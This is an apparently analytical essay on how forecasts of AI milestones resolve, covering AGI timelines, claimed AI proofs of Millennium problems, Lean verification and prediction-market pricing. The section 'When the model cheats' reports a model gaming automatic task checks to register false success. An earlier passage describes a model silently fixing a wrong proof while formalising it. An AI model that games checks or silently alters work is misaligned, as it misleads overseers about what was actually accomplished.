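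News can change a forecast date much faster than the passage of time does. In August 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI systems able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's study of Anthropic, he and his colleagues judged that such systems would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

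A median can also move because different people are forecasting. In April 2022, about 60 new forecasters joined the weakly general AI question within a few days, increasing their number by about 20%. The blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) reported a median of 2033 later that month, then 2029 in an update.

None of these movements should be extrapolated. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a reader calculated that the predicted date had been getting closer by 16 years per year since the start of 2022. At that rate, AGI would have arrived on 31 October 2023. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the date will always stay two years away because it moved later in 2025 and 2026.

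A median date that passes without the event is only weak evidence against the forecast. When the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, the event comes after the median date half the time. Several missed medians on this question wouldn't be independent failures either, because mostly the same people were forecasting the same event.

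The lower quartile of the October 2026 forecast was 23 September 2026, so the forecasters gave a 25% chance that the resolution date was already at least a month in the past. This can make sense under the early wording of Metaculus' question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which sets the resolution date as the day somebody first publicly describes a qualifying system, even if the judges accept it only later. Part of the forecast is therefore the chance that the judges will decide an existing system qualified, and the lack of a verdict so far doesn't rule that out.

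## How do the resolution criteria decide whether a first has happened?

Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems also depend on how judges assess existing work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. People had forecast such an event for years, but by December the announcement had settled hardly any of their questions because most of the criteria require more than a proof.

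### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether an idealised, incompressible three-dimensional fluid whose motion starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay's official statement of the problem lists four statements, and that proving any one of them would win the prize. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth for ever, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. C and D allow an outside force to push the fluid.

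OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, while the total energy stays finite. OpenAI ran many copies of an unreleased model as agents, AI programs that carry out a task with little supervision. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

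The outside force could affect how a question resolves. OpenAI's proof could count for a question that refers to Clay's official statement, but not for one whose author described the problem from memory and left out the force, because the proof doesn't show whether a fluid can blow up with nothing pushing it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge claimed to have settled this in a 79-page paper on 20 November, but Hindustan Times reports that they had not released a data file needed to check a key step.

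### How much of the work did people do?

Some forecasting questions require the AI system to work alone, or without mathematical ideas from people. OpenAI says its staff guided the agents a good deal. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). When the agents solved a version of the Euler problem, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

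If this account is complete, people chose the problems and directed the search, but the agents produced the new mathematical ideas. Outsiders have described the work differently. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the proof the joint output of mathematicians and AI models. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian radio, wrote that a few mathematicians coordinated the process without shaping its content as experts. Two judges relying on different descriptions could reach opposite verdicts on whether the AI system had worked independently.

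Credit is also disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, and released their own results a few hours before OpenAI's announcement, including a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI says it started its project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the underlying issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

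In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster, who says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his Codex sessions, which contained the pair's drafts, and got no answer about training. On 8 September OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release. The company thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but couldn't rule this out. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has also said that an internal investigation confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training", but that investigation is the only evidence for this.

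Most forecasting questions don't depend on who deserves the credit, but the Manifold question on solving a Millennium problem before 2030 forbids people to add any new mathematical insight. It doesn't specify whether an insight can reach the model through its training data, and the word "new" is also open to interpretation. Buckmaster credits the strategy of forcing a blow-up to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for several years. Nearly every proof builds on published ideas, so a sensible judge would probably allow their strategy, but ideas from unpublished drafts would be harder to rule on.

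### What the Lean check established

Lean can check the steps of a proof, but people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem. They also have to check that a written paper contains the same argument as the code.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of how a written proof and its Lean code can differ. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the factorisation to (x + 1)(x − 1)² and produced a valid Lean proof, even though the written proof was still wrong.

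Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. At one point, the paper claims a bound on a function that depends on four more derivatives (rates of change) of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five more, so its bound is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean check shows the theorem is true but doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. They don't claim to have found an error in it.

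*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports OpenAI's response that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would be harmless if a question resolves only on whether the theorem has a valid proof. It matters more if the question requires a peer-reviewed paper, because referees will read the paper and may find gaps that are not in the code.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a certified answer doesn't solve a mathematical problem until people have a proof they can understand and use. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but a poor basis for resolving a bet, because mathematicians come to understand a proof gradually and at different times. The Clay Mathematics Institute's requirement that a solution be generally accepted creates a milder form of the same difficulty.

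### Where the prize stands

On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". As of early December 2026, there was no sign that a journal had published the proof. Clay's two-year wait starts when a qualifying outlet publishes the proof, so it had probably not begun. If a journal published the proof in June 2027, Clay could not consider it until June 2029.

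A question about whether Clay recognises a solution could resolve Yes even if nobody collects the prize money. Perelman turned down his million dollars after Clay had announced the award. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Port adds that Clay has not offered it and that the prize rules don't mention AI. The rules allow Clay to give the money to one person or divide it among several, so Clay may have to decide who, if anyone, should receive it.

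### How the earlier forecasts would resolve

The table compares seven forecasts with what had happened by early December 2026. The LEAP figures are the median expert forecasts from a question in the panel's second round.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Window | Forecast given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, before July 2025 | An AI system solves one of the remaining problems | Before July 2025 | 1% | No. OpenAI's claim came 14 months after the deadline |
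| Manifold, July 2025 | AI generates the proof without new human insight, and either a journal publishes it after peer review or Clay accepts it | Before 2030 | 31% | Open. Publication may be enough, if the judge accepts the amount of human help |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists, and Clay recognises the solution | By the end of 2027 | 10% | Almost certain to be No, because of the two-year wait |
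| LEAP, 2025 | The same | By the end of 2030 | 20% | Open. A qualifying outlet has to publish by the end of 2028 |
| LEAP, 2025 | The same | By the end of 2040 | 60% | Open, and likely to be Yes |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem to fall | No fixed date | 38% | Probably Yes, if OpenAI's proof counts as the next solution |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | An AI system working independently settles a problem, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the result | Forecasters give a date | Median of December 2035 | Open. There is no journal paper yet, and "independently" is in dispute |

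A question that relied on press reports might have resolved Yes on the first day. On 8 September Scientific American reported that someone had solved a Millennium problem "for the second time ever". Quanta Magazine also announced a solution in its headline, but its article added the condition that the result "holds up to further scrutiny".

The answer to the question about the next problem to be solved could depend on whether the judge orders solutions by announcement or by formal acceptance. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof ten weeks before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Riemann proof could be formally accepted first. Alpöge and Claude produced that proof together, so a Yes would then require the judge to count joint work as a solution by AI.

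The median expert's 20% is for recognition by Clay before the end of 2030, which is a much stricter condition than a proof by September 2026, so the headlines don't show that the experts were far too cautious. An expert who thought Clay had a 50% chance of recognising a timely solution within the window would have needed to give a 40% chance to a solution appearing in print by the end of 2028 to reach 20% overall. An expert who expected no delay at Clay would have needed only 20%. The published forecast doesn't show which of these the experts assumed.

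### Half of a Millennium problem

Solving the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces, requires proving first that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and second that it allows no massless particles (the "mass gap"). On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied. The committee had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, but said it didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished.

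OpenAI's existence proof shouldn't count as solving the problem, because the other half, the mass gap, is still unproven. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint he guessed that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off". If a person eventually proves the mass gap by building on OpenAI's proof, a question about AI solving the problem alone would resolve No, but LEAP's question about substantial assistance would probably resolve Yes.

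### Testing a superforecaster's reasoning

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP, explained his answers to the LEAP question in the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The experts and the superforecasters both had medians of about 20% for 2030.

#### Reading the rules

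To count as "substantially assisting", the AI must contribute a part of the solution that a panel of five mathematicians in the relevant field agrees is original, important, and probably beyond what people could have produced without AI. Mayland thought some judges might interpret this loosely, so he allowed for some uncertainty. The Navier–Stokes proof should pass this test easily, since even people who stress the staff's role accept that AI did much of the work.

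Mayland then looked up Clay's rules, which include a two-year wait after publication. For recognition by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and Clay would have had to approve it almost as soon as the wait ended. He considered this so unlikely that he lowered his forecast to 2%.

Events have supported this step more clearly than any other. An AI system produced a proof well before the end of 2027, but the answer for 2027 will still almost certainly be No. If so, Mayland's 2% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the median expert's 10%. He gained this small advantage by reading a page of rules, without having to predict anything about AI.

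#### The age of the problems

The interviewer suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, because one problem had been solved since Clay announced the prizes. Mayland replied that the problems are much older than the prizes, roughly 100 years old on average. He concluded that progress had been slow, though he didn't quantify this.

Seven problems open for 100 years each make 700 problem-years, with one solution. A solution must be published by the end of 2028 to count by 2030, so the six open problems add 21 problem-years from mid-2025. The chance of a solution in that time is about 21/700, or 3%. Counting from 2000 instead gives only about 155 problem-years and raises the chance to 14%.

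The later start is better, for the same reason as with Hilbert's list, but even the higher rate fits recent events badly. If the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both stand, two problems were solved in the 18 months after mid-2025. At one solution per 155 problem-years, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 600. The old rate almost certainly no longer applies. Mayland was right not to rely on it, because a forecast based on it could not have come anywhere near 40%.

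#### Demis Hassabis's statement

A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast the most. In early 2025 Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to judge whether this was hype or a serious estimate from someone with inside knowledge. He gave it considerable weight and was surprised that the rest of the panel seemed not to have.

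A year and a half from early 2025 is the middle of 2026, and OpenAI announced its proof that September, so Hassabis was close on the date. The press reports were right about the problem, but a different company solved it first. This didn't matter for the LEAP question, which covers AI from any company, but a forecaster who had used his remark to bet on Google DeepMind would have been wrong.

One good prediction isn't enough to show that statements by company leaders deserve this much weight. A later section examines the wider record of forecasts, which is a better test. Relying on an eminent person could also have badly misled a forecaster. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, the mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the Millennium problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". Hassabis had better evidence about current AI systems,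 which is a reason to prefer his view, but he also had a commercial interest in optimism.

#### Judging his own errors in advance

Mayland also did a pre-mortem, in which he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He might have believed too much of the hype, or he might have assumed that whatever is hard for people must be hard for AI. He thought the second mistake was more likely, because AI systems would only get better. He said he didn't know how much weight to give mathematics benchmark scores, since the Millennium problems require long periods of deep thought.

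The 88-hour proof suggests that he was right about which mistake was more likely. It also shows that the long time people spend on a problem is a poor guide to how long an AI system needs.

#### The 40% and the 80%

Neither of his later forecasts has resolved. For the 2030 forecast, the difficult mathematics seems finished, but several procedural steps remain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a qualifying outlet publishes the Navier–Stokes proof by the end of 2028, a 90% chance that mathematicians then accept it, and a 60% chance that Clay decides before the end of 2030. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 43%, hardly more than Mayland's forecast before anyone had announced a proof. The Riemann proof could also lead to a Yes, but it would face many of the same delays.

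The outcome depends most on how quickly Clay recognizes a solution, and there is only one precedent. Mayland noted that seven years passed between the publication of Perelman's proof and Clay's announcement that it had met the conditions. With the same delay, a Navier–Stokes proof published in 2027 would be recognized in 2034, so the 2030 question would resolve No. Mayland suggested that these rules might explain the panel's lower forecasts. His 40% could still prove less accurate than the panel's forecasts, even if he is right to expect a solution soon.

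Even a seven-year delay leaves plenty of time before the 2040 deadline. The question would resolve No only if every current claim failed and no other solution replaced them, if Clay refused to recognise work by AI, or if the five mathematicians rejected AI's contribution. A forecaster with the facts of December 2026 should probably assign a probability well above 80%.

### One model, two scores

When the milestone is a test score, the criteria have to specify the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model sees and remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' neutral harness and 99.9% with a special one, so a question with a 90% threshold could resolve either way.

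With a threshold of 60%, both runs would resolve the question Yes. An ambiguity in the criteria may therefore matter only if a result falls near the threshold, which a question writer can't know in advance.

There are good reasons to use either harness, but the question has to specify which one it is about. A neutral harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, while a special one shows what a model and its software can do together, which is also how people use them.

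### When the model cheats

Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often, METR obtained three different time horizons for it, depending on how it scored the cheating.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It completes four properly, fails three, and gets the automatic check to report success on the other three without doing the work required.

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate |
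|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4/10 = 40% |
| Leave them out | 4/7 = 57% |
| Count them as successes | 7/10 = 70% |

A question about the first model to succeed on half of such tasks would resolve No under the first treatment and Yes under the other two. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do. Counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have done some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out assumes the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. For a question about useful work, counting cheating as failure seems best, since an employer couldn't use the results.

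### A share that looked like a probability

People can also misreport a forecast when they overlook what the question asked. LEAP described several scenarios for AI progress and asked its panellists what share of the panel would choose each one as the closest match to events. The first reports presented these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios.

The average answer can be very different from the probability of the scenario. Suppose every panellist is certain that 25% of the panel will choose the fastest scenario. The average answer is 25%, but the panel gives no chance to a majority choosing that scenario. Now suppose every panellist sees a 25% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 75% chance that nobody will. The average answer is again 25%, but here it equals the probability that a majority will choose it. The average alone can't distinguish these cases. To get a probability,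 LEAP would have had to ask for one, such as the chance that more than half the panel would choose the fastest scenario.

### A checklist for resolution criteria

Anyone who writes or answers a question about an AI first can check these points before putting a number on it:

- What exactly counts as the achievement? For a named problem, the question should link to the official statement and specify whether solving part of it is enough.
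- What may people contribute? "Independently" is too vague. It is clearer to list what people may do, such as choosing the problem, writing prompts or passing ideas between agents, and to cover unpublished work in the training data.
- Which date has to fall within the window? If the criteria include a compulsory delay, subtract it from the deadline to find the last day on which the achievement can still count.
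- Which source decides? In November 2026 one Hindustan Times article reported that two Lean organisations had certified the Riemann proof, while Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* stated that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the formal statement. A resolver should go to the organisations' own statement.
- What happens if the official body doesn't act, or changes its rules?
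- For a test, which version, harness and number of attempts count, and how does the scorer treat cheating?
- What happens if someone finds an error after the question has resolved?
- Is the answer a probability, a share or a date?
- Would two people who read the criteria separately resolve a few awkward imaginary cases in the same way?

A question about the Millennium problems that follows this list might require a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish, before 1 January 2030, a complete proof of one of the statements that Clay's official description accepts as a solution. An AI system must have produced every new idea in the proof, according to the paper's account of who did what. People may choose the problem, write prompts and pass the AI's ideas between agents. A paper that the journal retracts before the deadline doesn't count, and three named mathematicians settle any dispute.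 OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could meet these criteria on the day a journal published it. The Riemann proof probably couldn't, because Alpöge chose the approach himself.

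## What does a market price on a first measure?

The price of a prediction market contract depends on what traders believe, how much money they have, how long the market holds that money and how they expect the judges to rule. The last three matter little for an election next week, but for an unlikely AI milestone several years away they can matter more than the probability itself.

### How trading moves the price

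Suppose the cheapest Yes shares on a milestone are 200 at 5 cents, 300 at 6 cents and 500 at 8 cents, and the next offer is at 11 cents. A trader who believes the probability is 10% expects to profit on every share below 10 cents, so she buys all 1,000 for $68. Anyone else who wants a share now has to pay 11 cents. If other people think that is too much, they will offer shares for less and the price will fall. The price settles when nobody who disagrees with it is willing to risk more money.

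The people selling to her are in effect betting on No. Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that on Kalshi and Polymarket, a bid of 60 cents for a Yes share is also an offer to sell a No share for 40 cents. Together, the two sides put in the $1 that the winner will receive.

This process ends near the true probability only if people with relevant information find the market, have money to spare and think the expected profit is worth the wait. Laboratory experiments suggest that it can work. In a 1988 study that Maresca reviews, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder gave traders different clues about an outcome, and prices came to reflect all the clues, although no trader had seen them all. In later experiments, this happened more reliably when traders had experience and the payoffs were simple.

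### Whose belief does the price measure?

Even in a well-functioning market, the price need not equal the traders' average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), Charles Manski models traders who care only about expected profit. Each trader bets their whole budget on Yes if they think the price is too low, or on No if they think it is too high. The model assumes that budgets are unrelated to beliefs and that no trader is big enough to move the price alone.

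Let π be the price of a Yes share and s the fraction of all the money that is bet on Yes. Yes buyers can afford s/π shares for every dollar in the market, and No buyers can afford (1 − s)/(1 − π). Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so the two numbers must be equal, which requires s = π. A price of 14% therefore means that 14% of traders believe the probability is above 14%.

The average belief can therefore be anywhere between π² and 2π − π². The Polymarket contract on OpenAI announcing AGI stood at 14% in May 2026, so its traders' average belief could have been anywhere from 2% to 26%. The average would be near 2% if 86% of traders thought an announcement impossible and the rest put the chance just above 14%, and near 26% if 86% put it just below 14% and the rest were certain of an announcement.

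Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that real traders seldom bet everything they have. They start with traders who have log utility, which means that a 1% increase in wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are. Such a trader, with wealth y and belief q, buys

shares of Yes = y × (q − π)/(π × (1 − π))

A negative result means the trader bets on No. Purchases and sales have to balance, so the sum of y × (q − π) over all traders must be zero. The price then equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.

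The two models can give very different prices for the same beliefs. In this example, nine traders have $100 each and believe the probability is 2%, while a tenth trader is more optimistic.

| The tenth trader | Price if everyone bets everything | Price with log utility |
|---|---|---|
| Has $100 and believes 60% | 10% | 7.8% |
| Has $100 and is certain of a Yes | 10% | 11.8% |
| Has $1,000 and believes 60% | 52.6% | 32.5% |

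In the last row, one rich enthusiast raises the price far above what nine out of ten traders believe, even with log utility. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that weighting by wealth may improve accuracy if good forecasters have grown rich from earlier bets. This is less likely for AI firsts, because traders have had few earlier ones to bet on.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested other assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within about one point of the average belief. The gap was largest near 0% and 100%, and it grew when people disagreed more. Extreme prices and wide disagreement are both common for distant AI milestones, so their case for reading a price as the average belief is weakest there.

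Marginal Revolution's economics blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that a price doesn't need to equal the average belief as long as it predicts events well. That is fair, so we can only settle how useful prices are by comparing them with outcomes. But even if every trader held the same correct belief, the price of a first-ever event far in the future could still be wrong.

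### Money tied up until the deadline

A trader who buys a share usually can't use the money for anything else until the market resolves or they sell the share. Suppose a milestone has a true chance of 1%, the market has three years to run, a safe investment pays 4% a year and the platform pays no interest. A dollar in the safe investment would grow to 1.04³, or about $1.125, over those three years.

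Buying No has to beat that. If Yes costs y, No costs 1 − y and pays out $0.99 on average, so the purchase is worthwhile only if

0.99/(1 − y) > 1.125

This requires y to be above 12.0%. Buying Yes is worthwhile only if 0.01/y > 1.125, so y must be below 0.89%. At any price in between, a trader who knows the true chance does better by staying out, so a price of 10% can persist even if every well-informed trader knows it is ten times the true chance.

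More generally, for a true chance p, a safe annual return r and T years until the market resolves, the band runs from p/(1 + r)^T to 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T. Its width doesn't depend on p. Over three years at 4%, it is about 11 percentage points. For an event with a 50% chance, the band runs from 44% to 56%. For an unlikely event, almost the whole band lies above the true chance.

| Time to run (true chance 1%, safe return 4%) | Buying Yes pays below | Buying No pays above |
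|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.99% | 2.0% |
| 1 year | 0.96% | 4.8% |
| 3 years | 0.89% | 12.0% |
| 10 years | 0.68% | 33.1% |

The calculation assumes that traders hold their shares until the market resolves. A trader who expects the price to fall next month can buy No now and sell early, but that is a bet on how other traders will behave.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that No shares in Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 cost around 96 cents for months. That price is better explained by what traders could earn elsewhere than by a belief that the Second Coming had a 4% chance. Buying No would earn about 4.2%, roughly what a safe investment pays, and would tie up the trader's money for most of the year.

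Gebele and Matthes estimated the return traders demand for this wait. They used Polymarket contracts on which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week, without a large reversal later. The average return was between 3% and 7% a year, depending on which of these contracts they used as the benchmark. Some of that return may reflect real doubt about the outcomes, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

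### Who pays interest, and how much it helps

If the platform pays interest on open positions, the band narrows. In November 2026, Kalshi paid eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 3.50% a year on both cash and positions. Kalshi began paying this interest in October 2024, at 4.05%. Interactive Brokers paid 3.13% on the market value of its forecast contracts in July 2026.

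Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in certain markets only. *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, from blocmates, reports that when the reward was introduced in 2025, it covered political and geopolitical markets, such as the 2028 US presidential election. Anyone reading a Polymarket price on an AI milestone should check whether that market qualifies.

The next table repeats the three-year calculation with interest. It assumes that the rates stay the same and that interest accrues on the purchase price, although platforms calculate it on the current market value.

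| Interest on the position | Trader's alternative | Buying Yes pays below | Buying No pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% a year | 0.89% | 12.0% |
| 3.13% | 4% a year | 0.97% | 3.7% |
| 3.50% | 4% a year | 0.98% | 2.6% |
| 4.00% | 4% a year | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3.50% | 10% a year | 0.82% | 19.0% |

Interest removes most of the problem for someone who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account. It helps much less for someone who would otherwise buy shares expecting a 10% annual return, although shares are riskier than a savings account.

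Maresca tested the effect of paying interest in simulated markets. In each market, ten traders run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had $10,000 apiece and partial information about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. When the payout was four days away, the final price was off by 2.0 percentage points on average. Moving the payout to two years away raised the error to 2.8 points, and paying 4% interest lowered it to 2.1. Interest had a larger effect on participation. The traders put 75% of their wealth into the four-day market, 17% into the two-year market without interest and 62% into the two-year market with interest.

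The extra error of 0.7 points is far below the 6 points that Maresca's version of an earlier theoretical model predicted. One likely reason is that the band shows only which errors nobody has a reason to correct, not whether traders would make them. All the simulated traders had good evidence about the event, so few would have pushed the price far from the truth. Markets on AI attract enthusiasts who may be willing to pay 5 cents for a 1% chance, so the extra error there could be larger.

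A market's design also affects how closely its prices match the probabilities. In some Polymarket events where exactly one of several outcomes will happen, traders can exchange a set of No shares for cash before the event resolves. Suppose a question asks which of six companies will reach a milestone first. Someone holding one No share on each of five companies is certain to win at least four of those bets, so they can exchange the shares immediately for $4 and a Yes share in the sixth company. With less money tied up, prices stay closer to the probabilities. A list of deadlines for one milestone doesn't qualify, because more than one of them can resolve Yes.

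### Fees and thin trading

Small trading costs can substantially distort the price of an unlikely event. If Yes costs 2 cents and the true chance is 1%, buying No at 98 cents earns 1 cent per share on average. A fee of 1 cent per share would remove that profit, even if the market resolved tomorrow. The same fee would hardly distort a price near 50 cents, where informed traders can easily disagree with the market by 10 points.

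Thin trading also makes the displayed price less reliable. Suppose the best bid for a Yes share is 2 cents and the lowest offer is 8 cents. Polymarket would show the midpoint, 5%, even if nobody had traded at that price. Kalshi shows the last trade, which may be a week old and have involved only a few dollars. Maresca's longer-running simulated markets were also thinner. The final gap between the best bid and the best offer was 1.3 cents in the four-day markets and 2.7 cents in the two-year ones.

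A thin market is also easier to manipulate. In the example at the start of this section, $68 was enough to double the asking price. A company that wanted its product to look close to a milestone could easily afford that.

### Why long shots tend to cost too much

The favourite–longshot bias is the tendency of prices to be too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Researchers first studied it in horse racing and have proposed several explanations for it.

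Tied-up money is one reason a market price can differ from an event's probability. It leaves long shots room to be overpriced but almost none to be underpriced. Gebele and Matthes found that correcting for the cost of waiting removed between 48% and 88% of the relationship between a contract's time to run and how far its price fell short of the outcome. This result covers contracts priced at 90 cents or more, which pay out if the corresponding long shot doesn't happen.

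Differences in belief can produce the same bias without a delay. In Manski's model, a price of 14% means that 86% of traders think the probability is lower than that. If the typical trader is right, the long shot is overpriced. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that traders betting against a long shot run out of money sooner, because a No share costs much more than a Yes share. They also show that very cautious traders would create the opposite bias, so the explanation depends on how much risk traders are willing to take.

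People may also enjoy betting on long shots, as they enjoy buying lottery tickets, or they may overestimate small probabilities.

If tied-up money causes the bias, the bias should shrink as the deadline approaches and when the platform starts paying interest. If differences in belief cause it, it should be worst on the questions that divide people most, such as whether a company will announce AGI. Paying interest wouldn't do much to reduce a bias caused by differences in belief or by a taste for long shots. Tied-up money can't be the whole explanation, because bets on horse races pay out within minutes and still show the bias, but it probably adds to the bias in markets with years to run.

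### Betting on the ruling

Traders get paid according to the ruling, so the price includes the chance that the ruling departs from the plain meaning of the question. Suppose a trader gives a company a 2% chance of building AGI by the deadline in the sense most people would accept. If that happens, she sees an 80% chance that the market resolves Yes. If it doesn't, she sees a 3% chance that the company makes a bold enough claim for a Yes anyway. The value of a Yes share to her is

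0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.5 cents

Almost two thirds of that value comes from the possibility of a Yes without AGI, so anyone who took the price as the probability of AGI would get more than double the actual probability. For likely events, the price is too low. If AGI had a 95% chance, the same assumptions about the judges would give a price of 76 cents.

Platforms differ in who decides how a market resolves. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome through the UMA Optimistic Oracle, and the proposal becomes final if nobody objects within two hours. Disputes can go to a vote. A trader may therefore have to predict how voters will read a phrase such as "achieved AGI", which has little to do with forecasting AI progress.

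### Insiders

Staff at AI companies learn about releases and research results before the public does. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew of the Navier–Stokes proof for at least the 17 hours it took to produce the Lean version. An employee who bought Yes shares in that time would have been betting on something that had already happened.

There is good evidence that people have used such knowledge. *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, February 2026), citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee after investigating the use of confidential information on prediction markets. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. The analytics firm Unusual Whales separately identified 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events across 60 accounts. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled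 its web browser. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who owned the accounts or what the owners knew.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he looked up the company's most-searched people of 2025 in an internal tool and bet on the list before Google published it, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, has also sued him. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The case concerns search rankings, not an AI milestone, but an employee could bet on an unpublished benchmark score in the same way.

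Both platforms say they are policing insider trading. Polymarket prohibits it, and says it flagged Spagnuolo's account and worked with the authorities. Kalshi has reported suspicious trades to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and tightened its compliance procedures.

Insiders can make a price more accurate while making the market worse for everyone else. Consider a market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell and who earns the difference. She gives a milestone a 5% chance. Suppose 10% of the people who trade with her are insiders who know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the milestone is coming, the next person has a 55% chance of buying Yes (all the insiders and half of the others). If it isn't, the chance is 45%. By Bayes' rule, a purchase should raise her estimate to

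0.05 × 0.55/(0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.45) = 6.0%

A sale should lower it to 4.1%. To avoid losing money, she has to charge at least 6.0 cents and pay at most 4.1 cents.

| Share of insiders | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Her estimate after five purchases in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 cents | 6.0 cents | 13% |
| 30% | 2.8 cents | 8.9 cents | 54% |

With more insiders, the price moves towards the truth much faster, but ordinary traders pay more when they buy and receive less when they sell. Some of them will leave, including people with useful public information about base rates or capability trends. The market may then predict an announcement very well a few hours ahead but poorly three years ahead, when insiders don't yet know anything that others don't.

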